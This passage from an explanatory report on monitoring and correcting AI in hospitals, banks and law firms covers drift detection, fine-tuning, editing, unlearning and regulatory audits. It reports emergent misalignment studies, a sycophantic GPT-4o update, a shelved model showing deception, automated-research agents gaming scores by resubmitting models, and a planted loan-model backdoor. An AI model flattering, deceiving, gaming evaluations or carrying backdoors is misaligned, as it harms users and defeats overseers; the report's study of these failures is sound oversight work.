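An organisation can test this on its own cases. Suppose a hospital takes 200 past decisions in which doctors followed the system's advice and recorded their own reasons. It removes the advice and the reasons and gives the files to other doctors. If they reach the same decision in 180 cases, the original doctors' reasons were probably enough to support most of those decisions without the system. If they do so in only 110, the advice probably influenced many of the decisions, and the recorded reasons don't fully explain why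 the patients got the treatment they did. The hospital should first check how often two of its doctors agree when neither has seen any advice, because on difficult cases they may not agree on many more than 110 out of 200.

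## Detecting and correcting errors once the system is in use

A hospital that has tested its letter-drafting tool and has doctors check the drafts will still send out some letters with mistakes, and may send out more over time. This change in performance, called drift, can come from the cases, the users or the model. A laboratory may begin reporting a test in different units, doctors may start to skim the drafts, or the supplier may replace the model. The hospital has to notice the change, find the cause and correct it without introducing other errors.

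### Signs of a problem

The most direct method is sampled review. Each week, someone draws a random sample of outputs, works out the right answer to each and counts the mistakes. This estimates the error rate across all outputs, including those nobody complained about. But review takes professionals' time, and *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that radiologists often resist requests to verify an AI tool's results as they work.

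Override rates are easy to collect, because software can record every time a professional changes or rejects an output. A sudden rise suggests that the outputs have got worse, but a fall may only mean that reviewers have stopped reading closely. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest also tracking how heavily staff edit drafts and how much text and time each request uses. A jump in text and time per request can indicate that the model's behaviour has changed.

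Complaints come in without extra work, but only about errors that people notice and have a reason to report. An applicant refused a loan may complain, while one who got a loan by mistake will not. Outcomes such as defaults and readmissions are stronger evidence, but they can take months or years to appear.

Logs of the system's inputs can give an earlier warning. Banks often compare recent applicants with those in the training data by using the population stability index:

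PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of people in group *i* in the training data and *a*ᵢ is the share now. Suppose 50% of the applicants in the training data had low incomes, 30% middle and 20% high, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted significantly. The result is just under the second threshold, so the bank should investigate. The scores may still be accurate, because the index measures only who is applying. For the same reason, if a recession makes people at every income level more likely to default but the mix of applicants stays the same, the errors will increase and the index won't change.

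*A global log for medical AI* (2025), which proposes a standard record of each use of clinical AI, describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model to pick chronically ill patients for nurses to contact. In mid-2023, monitoring software flagged a change in the recorded values of a blood enzyme, one of the model's inputs. The researchers later ran the model with and without corrected values to estimate the effect. They note that the same change in a more influential input could have altered the patients' scores.

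### How long a sample takes to reveal a rise

Suppose 2% of the hospital's letters normally contain a mistake, and it wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it happens (80% power). The number of letters it has to review is

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

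where *p*₀ is 0.02, *p*₁ is 0.04, and the normal distribution gives *z*₁ = 1.645 for the 5% and *z*₂ = 0.842 for the 80%. The answer is about 390 letters, or some 20 weeks at 20 a week. The hospital would expect about 8 mistakes at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13. If it sends 1,000 letters a day, about 2,800 extra wrong letters will have gone out by then.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Outputs to review | At 20 a week | At 100 a week |
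|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,400 | 70 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 4% | about 390 | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 6% | about 120 | 6 weeks | just over a week |

These figures assume that the reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch 60%, they will record a rise from 1.2% to 2.4%, and detecting it will take about 660 letters, or 33 weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital runs one test at the end. Running the test every week and acting on the first bad result would cause many more false alarms. Factories solved this problem long ago with the cumulative sum chart. In this example, the chart adds 0.69 to a running total for each wrong letter and subtracts 0.02 for each correct one. The total never falls below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it passes a set limit. Each change to the total is the logarithm of the result's probability at a 4% error rate divided by its probability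 at a 2% error rate. The alarm comes sooner after a large jump in errors than after a small one.

### Monitoring a capability across several tasks

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks and can't review hundreds of outputs for each one. Kellogg and her co-authors propose capability-based monitoring, which groups the tasks by the capability they rely on, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts.

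An older clinical model, such as a sepsis model, learns from a particular group of patients, so its accuracy tends to fall as the patients change. A general language model isn't trained for one task in one population, so a hospital can't assume the same steady decline. Its performance varies instead with the prompts, the age of its knowledge and the way staff write records, and a weakness in summarising can affect every task that involves a summary.

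In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing in all three tasks, but too rarely for any one task to stand out. When the hospital combines the reviewers' reports, it sees that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the inputs fixes the omissions in all three tasks.

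If reviewers read 20 outputs a week from each of the three tasks and pool the results, they reach the 390 outputs needed under the sampling formula in six and a half weeks instead of 20 weeks. But if the error rate doubles in only one task, the combined rate rises only from 2% to about 2.7%. Detecting that increase takes about 3,000 outputs, or 50 weeks, compared with 20 weeks if reviewers monitor the faulty task by itself.

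The same problem arises when a supplier pools results from several hospitals. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) simulated drift at several sites using real breast cancer images. Monitoring each site separately beat pooled monitoring in every version tested, improving a combined measure of missed drift and false alarms by 1.4–10.3%. A deployer therefore needs to monitor both pooled and separate results, and to allow for the extra false alarms that come from running more tests.

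Kellogg and colleagues suggest reducing the work of review by having another language model, known as a judge, screen the outputs and pass suspicious ones to a person. The judge can also drift, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that it regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already marked. A change in those scores shows that the judge has changed. Clinicians also have to review fresh cases, including outputs the judge accepted.

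*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and system stability, while the organisations that adopt the system monitor how it affects their work and users. But hospitals can't rely on developers to do their part. According to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework*, some suppliers don't monitor how their tools perform at each hospital, and those that do never cover everything.

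### Retraining

Once a deployer has found the cause of a fault, it can often correct the fault by changing the instructions, the retrieved documents or the filters. If that fails, someone with access to the parameters has to change them. Every method of changing parameters carries the risk seen in the two-weight credit scorer, where correcting one applicant's score can make another's less accurate.

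Retraining means fitting the model again, usually on the old records plus recent cases. It suits small models such as credit scorers, because they take minutes or hours to train. Retraining a large language model from scratch costs far too much for a bank or hospital.

Developers usually measure success by accuracy on recent cases kept out of the training data. But an improvement in overall accuracy can hide many new errors. Suppose a bank's old model gets 900 of 10,000 test applicants wrong and its new one gets 800 wrong. The new model may have corrected 500 of the old errors and made 400 new ones. The bank will see this only if it compares the two models' decisions applicant by applicant.

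Training rewards a model for matching its examples, including any mistakes in them, so a hospital should retrain on letters that someone has checked against the record rather than on every letter doctors approved.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few thousand examples. In a popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains a small addition to them. A table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces it with

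*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and, for example, 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer then has only 262,144 numbers to train, and can restore the old model by removing the addition. But *BA* is part of the calculation for every request, so changing few numbers doesn't limit the change to few outputs.

Developers measure success on examples of the task that they held back from training. A law firm that fine-tunes a model to use its house style would check new drafts for style. That test wouldn't reveal whether the model had become more likely to invent a case.

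Ordinary medical fine-tuning has had side effects of this kind. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tested models in conversations where the user pressed for unsafe medical help, compared two general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. Medical fine-tuning doesn't always reduce safety, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the general models it was built on, while three other families were less safe.

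### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, for example suggesting that a user unhappy with her husband hire a killer. The original model never did so on the same questions. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model.

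The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. They suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

Training a model on bad professional advice can also make it broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

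Two later experiments trained open models on harmful medical or financial advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used a small Qwen model, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a much larger Llama model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, which prevented significant misalignment in five of the six models tested. The table includes the sixth model.

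| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code | about 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | harmful medical advice | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | risky financial advice | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | risky financial advice | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | half risky financial advice, half ordinary conversation | 18% |

The rates come from different questions and graders, so they don't show which model is worst. Even for one model, the rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model fine-tuned on wrong career advice misbehaved most on questions about safety and harm,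 and less on everyday personal ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein also dispute how common the problem is. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and the insecure code made only two of them significantly more misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before it appeared, so the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early. With medical training data, stopping early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

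Betley and colleagues studied one model with 32 billion parameters and doubted that stopping early would be enough. For code, the larger study is better evidence on that point. It is less reassuring about advice, because Haseeb and Tahir's model, with only 3 billion parameters, still gave misaligned answers to more than a quarter of the unrelated questions.

Some hospital records contain mistakes, so a hospital that trains a model on them may unintentionally teach it bad advice. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers used for training were wrong. At 5%, they found no misaligned answers in their tests, but an internal feature linked to the misbehaviour had become more active. A hospital that checks its training data should be able to keep errors well below 25%, so the greater risk is probably that ordinary medical fine-tuning will make the model less cautious.

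A small amount of corrective training may reverse the damage, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though that version remained more likely to write insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that the corrective examples need not match the original ones. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and found that the apparently quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. A deployer should therefore test a model broadly before assuming that a hundred good examples have repaired it.

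*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. The benchmark compares the fine-tuned model with the original and with a version trained on good answers to the same prompts. It leaves out test items on the subject of the training data and checks whether the model has become less capable. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in the kinds of misalignment they showed. This matters to a bank, because a model that has started to flatter customers needs a different response from one that has started to discriminate against them.

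### Editing a single fact

Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, but a language model keeps giving the old one. Knowledge editing is meant to correct the model's answer by calculating new weights, without further training.

Many editing methods treat a layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer multiplies an incoming list of activations *k* by its weights *W*. Let *k* represent the drug's name, and let *v* be the output that would lead the model to state the new dose. In its simplest form, the edit is

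*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The new weights give exactly *v* when the input is *k*, but they also change the output for any other input that overlaps with *k*. If *k* is (1, 0) and the model represents a second drug as (0.3, 0.95), the second drug receives 30% of the change. ROME, a method from 2022, adjusts the formula so that the outputs for common inputs change less. AlphaEdit, a newer method, restricts the change to directions that a large sample of existing facts doesn't use.

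Researchers test whether the edited model gives the new answer, applies it to new situations and keeps its other knowledge. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Memorization* with questions from medical entrance exams. For each model, they picked facts it had wrong, edited the model to correct them and tested it again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one of the two question sets.

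| Method | The edited fact | The fact in a new situation | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 |

The questions have four options, so a model that dropped its old answer and picked another at random would be right 33% of the time. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT did no better than that, and the edited model got more than a third of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Including a short explanation in the edit along with the answer raised average results by 6–11%.

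The damage can build up when a deployer makes many edits. After 50 edits with MEMIT, the same Llama model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 77.9% to zero, and the model produced strings of random punctuation. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, it still scored 76.5%, but its results on other medical questions fell by 9.5%, and a Qwen model's fell by 28.3%. All the models were small, and larger ones may be more robust.

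Standard tests can miss side effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had edited using ROME on facts such as the capital of Albania. A test based on yes-or-no answers found almost no change in the model's behaviour. But when the researchers compared longer answers, they found that the edited model often digressed into Albanian or Soviet politics and was more likely to justify harm and deception.

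*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a small edit to the weights can have large effects because some directions in the model's internal values normally carry very weak signals, which even a slight change can overwhelm. To look for such effects, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks other sentences that need the same words, measures changes in the model's predictions on random text, and repeats general tests after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits.

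When a drug's dose limit changes, a hospital does better to put the new limit in the documents the model retrieves and in the rule engine that checks the output, where the change affects no other drug.

### Unlearning

A law firm may discover that it fine-tuned a model on a client's confidential file, or a patient may withdraw consent after their records were used in training. The organisation can delete the data, but the model's weights still reflect it. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data (the forget set) while preserving performance on the rest (the retain set).

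A common method reverses training for the forget set and continues ordinary training on the retain set:

*w* ← *w* + η · ∂*L*_forget/∂*w* − η · ∂*L*_retain/∂*w*

The first change makes the model worse at predicting the confidential text, and the second is meant to limit the damage to its performance on everything else. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining without that data achieves this by definition and is practical for a credit-scoring model. Retraining a large language model usually costs too much, so researchers instead check whether they can still extract the information from the altered model.

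Attackers can often recover knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, cites an experiment in which attackers without access to the model's weights recovered 54% of such knowledge by adding specially chosen text to their prompts. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering it by emphasising key words in the question.

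Later fine-tuning can also bring the knowledge back, even if the new data doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of this to new examples whose sentence structure resembles that of the examples the model was trained to forget. A firm's model could therefore pass an unlearning test and later regain the knowledge when the firm fine-tunes it to update its drafting style.

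Unlearning does have some lasting effect. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had unlearned material and were then taught it again regained much of their original accuracy, but not all of it. Unlearning can therefore help reduce how often a model repeats something, but it doesn't let a law firm assure a client that the information is gone. A firm that keeps client files in a searchable store for the model to retrieve, rather than training the model on them, can delete the file itself.

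### Automated correction of known failures

The studies of editing and unlearning suggest that changing a language model's parameters is a poor way to correct it. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, present the strongest evidence that some kinds of failure respond well to further training. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. Several of these failures matter directly to professional users, including sycophancy, prompt injection, revealing private information and making claims that a source doesn't support.

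Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score on each benchmark was the percentage by which the method narrowed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and nothing on another would score zero overall, whereas one that closed 40% on both would score 40%. A separate program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

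For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

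The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, rejecting any change that made one of them significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke the failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

These results depend on good tests. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The researchers checked for lost ability in only three areas, so a method could have damaged a model's knowledge of drug interactions without anyone noticing. They also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, though none of these was among the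 methods reported.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where results are hard to check, automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A hospital faces a version of this problem if it wants an agent to correct omissions in its discharge letters. Sycophancy has public benchmarks, but nobody has published one for omissions in that hospital's letters, so the hospital or its supplier would have to build several good tests for them before an agent could reliably correct them.

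### Changes the deployer did not choose

A model's parameters can change even if its deployer never modifies them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy. A clinic whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would have been using a different model from the one they used on Thursday.

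A supplier may also catch a problem before deployers do. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A deployer planning to move its agents to the new model would have had to keep them on the old one longer than expected.

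Sometimes a supplier has no choice about withdrawing a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. A law firm that relied on one of them had to do without it for nearly three weeks, even if it had been working well.

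### Pinning, regression tests and rollback

A deployer can avoid some unexpected changes by pinning the version, which means requesting a particular dated release of a model instead of the latest one. Suppliers don't offer this for every product, and they eventually retire old releases. They may also still change their own instructions and filters around a pinned model.

A model kept at a fixed version can become wrong as the knowledge in its field changes. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) notes that knowledge about genetic variants and treatment guidelines keeps changing, and calls for periodic revalidation and records of which version and data sources a system used. A law firm's model can become outdated in the same way when a court overturns a leading case.

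Before moving to a new version, the deployer runs a regression test, which compares the old and new versions' answers to each case in the same set. The set includes every serious failure the deployer has found so far. Suppose a hospital uses 500 cases. The new version gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split of 15 to 5 or worse would occur only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the hospital should first run the old version twice to see how many answers change without a new version.

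Running a regression test before a changed system goes into use reveals differences in its behavior much faster than sampled review, and before any patient is affected. But the test finds only the kinds of failure it checks for, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, so the deployer should review more outputs than usual in the weeks after a change.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The deployer has to keep the old model together with its instructions, filters and search index, because the new instructions may not suit it. When Anthropic had to withdraw its models, customers needed a different fallback, such as another supplier's model that they had already tested on the same cases, or staff who could do the work by hand.

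Restoring the old version doesn't correct the outputs the faulty one produced. If the log records which version wrote each letter, the hospital can find the affected patients and check their letters. Without that record, the hospital would have to check every letter from the period.

### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices normally need the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new application, they would have a reason to leave known faults uncorrected. Since December 2022, US law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again.

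FDA guidance from 2024 recommends a plan in three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks set in advance, and release the update. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination.

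Suppose a company sells a tool that detects bleeding on brain scans. Its plan for updates might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated model finds at least 90% of bleeds on a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The plan might also require the model to meet both standards on each make of scanner, so that the overall results can't hide a decline on one of them. If an update fails, the old version stays in use. The company can't use the plan to extend the tool to children's scans if the FDA cleared it only for adults, because that would change its intended use.

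The plan works because the manufacturer knows what it wants to change and can measure whether the change succeeded. Such a plan is harder to write for a device built on another company's language model. The manufacturer can specify how it will test a new release, but the supplier decides what to change and when to withdraw the old release.

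## Inspecting a system from outside: what regulators ask for and can verify

The FDA judges a change plan on evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Most outside supervisors of devices, banks and lawyers are in a similar position. They did not train the system and do not use it, so what they can verify depends on what the developer and deployer show them and what the law lets them demand.

### What each kind of access can establish

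| Access to | What a supervisor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | what the developer intended and which steps it reports taking | whether the account is accurate and complete |
| Test results | how the system did on the developer's cases | whether those cases resemble real ones, and whether the developer left out bad results |
| Queries | how the system responds to cases the supervisor chooses | rare failures, causes, and whether customers get the same model |
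| Logs | what the system did for real people | how it will handle cases that have not come up |
| Parameters | which model it is, and where a targeted search makes it fail | what most of the computation means |
| Staff and training records | why the developer made its choices and which problems it knew about | problems that nobody at the company noticed |

Examiners can answer some questions well by querying a system. To find out whether a lender's scoring model responds to postcodes, an examiner can submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the postcode, and count the decisions that change. The lender doesn't have to reveal anything else about the model.

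Random queries are a poor way to find rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor needs about 300,000 of them to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that affects one request in 100,000. An auditor with the model's parameters can search for the failure directly by calculating the slope of the output with respect to every input, using the same calculus that training uses to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. If a model has 1,000 inputs, one such calculation shows which small changes would move the output most, and it takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. To get the same information from queries, the auditor has to run the original case and then 1,000 altered copies.

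*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. With access to the parameters, an auditor can also examine the model without the filters around it, or train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Internal values can reveal a problem before the outputs do. This happened when Wang's team trained a model on health answers, 5% of which were wrong, and an auditor limited to queries would have passed that model.

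Queries are least reliable when the developer is dishonest. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how the developer of a loan model could plant a secret way for applicants to get approved. The model checks whether the small details of an application form a valid digital signature, and if they do, it reverses its decision. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can find such an application in a practical number of queries. For some kinds of model, they proved that even an inspector with the parameters and training data could not detect the change. The result is mathematical, and there is no sign that any bank's supplier has done this.

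A supervisor also has to know that the model it tests is the one customers get, because a company could send an auditor's queries to a more careful version. An auditor with access to the parameters can compute a fingerprint, a short number that changes if any parameter changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. The auditor can also use logs to draw 300 real decisions at random and rerun them on the model it received. If every result matches, probably fewer than about 1% of real decisions came from something else. A language model that picks its words at random will not repeat its output exactly unless the log also stores the random numbers it used.

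Developers have good reasons not to send copies of valuable parameters to every regulator. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the developer's machines, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. But access is of little use without people who know how to use it, and most professional regulators employ few machine learning specialists.

Interviews with staff can reveal problems that test results don't. A regulator would have seen no problem in the test scores for OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, but might have learned of one by speaking to the expert testers.

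### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has authorised many devices that contain image classifiers, but MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. On August 18, 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to AI-enabled devices.

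The FDA says its paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect, and does not address whether current law would allow the approaches it discusses. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it for the public, who had until October 19 to respond. Manufacturers can therefore use the FDA's paper to see what the agency is considering, but it contains no requirements for them to comply with.

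Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first idea, a grid for assessing risk. One axis is autonomy, which rises from functions that only inform, to those that direct a person's action, to those that act under supervision, to those that act by themselves. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The evidence the FDA expects would depend on a function's place on the grid, not on whether it contains a language model. A tool that explains a blood test to a doctor and one that adjusts a patient's sedation by itself might use the same model, but the second would need much stronger evidence.

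On the autonomy axis, a tool counts as less risky if a person stands between its output and the patient. In the trials described earlier, doctors often followed wrong advice, so a tool that directs a doctor's action may in practice be nearly as risky as one that acts alone. The FDA could ask the manufacturer to show how many of the tool's errors its users catch.

The second idea is competency assessment, which the FDA based broadly on how physicians train and qualify. According to the law firm Katten, the manufacturer first measures the device against benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirms the results in clinical use. This approach suits a device that answers open questions. Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, but an examiner can test a sample, as a medical exam does. The clinical stage is essential, since Epic's sepsis model performed much worse at a real hospital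 than the developer had reported.

After release, the manufacturer might have to monitor the foundation model as well as its own product, which is hard if it rents the model from a supplier that may not report every change.

Lenz also lists master files for foundation models among the paper's subjects. Device makers already use master files for components such as plastics. The component's supplier sends confidential details to the FDA, which reads them when it reviews a product containing the component. The product's maker never sees them. A foundation model's developer could similarly file one description of the model's training data, tests and known weaknesses for every device built on it. This would overcome secrecy between companies, the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity. However, the developer would have to be willing to take part and to update the file whenever the model changed.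 A developer with a billion users may not do this for a few makers of medical devices.

### Bank models and SR 26-2

US bank supervisors have been inspecting models for longer. From 2011, their main text was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which includes credit scorers but excludes programs that only apply written rules.

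The agencies ask a bank to rate each model by its inherent risk, which rises with complexity and poor data, and by its materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business it affects. More material models get more scrutiny. Validation consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Checking conceptual soundness means examining the model's design, assumptions and data, and the evidence its developers gathered. For a scorecard, a reviewer can ask whether each fact should count and in which direction. A neural network has no explicit theory of this kind to review. The agencies accept that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical for some models. Examiners should treat interpretability measurements with care, because different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision.

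Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects 200 defaults, and 260 occur. If the 2% estimate were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would usually be within about 28 of 200, so the model probably underestimates the risk. But in a recession many borrowers default together, so the bank has to find out whether the extra defaults reflect a flaw in the model or the state of the economy. An examiner can do this calculation from the bank's records, without access to the model's parameters.

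The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. A bank fails this test if only the person who built its credit model understands it, or if the reviewer's objections never delay a launch. An examiner can look in the bank's files for evidence of challenge, such as changes that reviewers requested. If they approved 60 models in a row without requesting any, the review may be very weak, though it's also possible that the developers are very good.

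These principles also apply to models a bank buys, although the vendor may withhold its code, data and method. The bank should still understand the design, validate the product itself or pay someone else to do it, and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. This last step, called outcomes analysis, is the easiest to do without the vendor's help.

SR 26-2 has limited force. SR 11-7 told banks to review every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the frequency vary with the model. The agencies also state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote keeps their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank never validated its credit model, an examiner therefore can't criticise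 it for ignoring SR 26-2. The examiner has to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law, which is harder before the model has caused losses.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. The senator argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight AI-related risks require.

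### Generative AI in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. A bank can use the guidance for a neural network that scores applicants, but it has to decide for itself which controls are appropriate for a language model that writes the refusal letters. It is less clear what applies when a language model extracts facts from an application and passes them to a scoring model.

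In its April bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. In September, Pape wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) that the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

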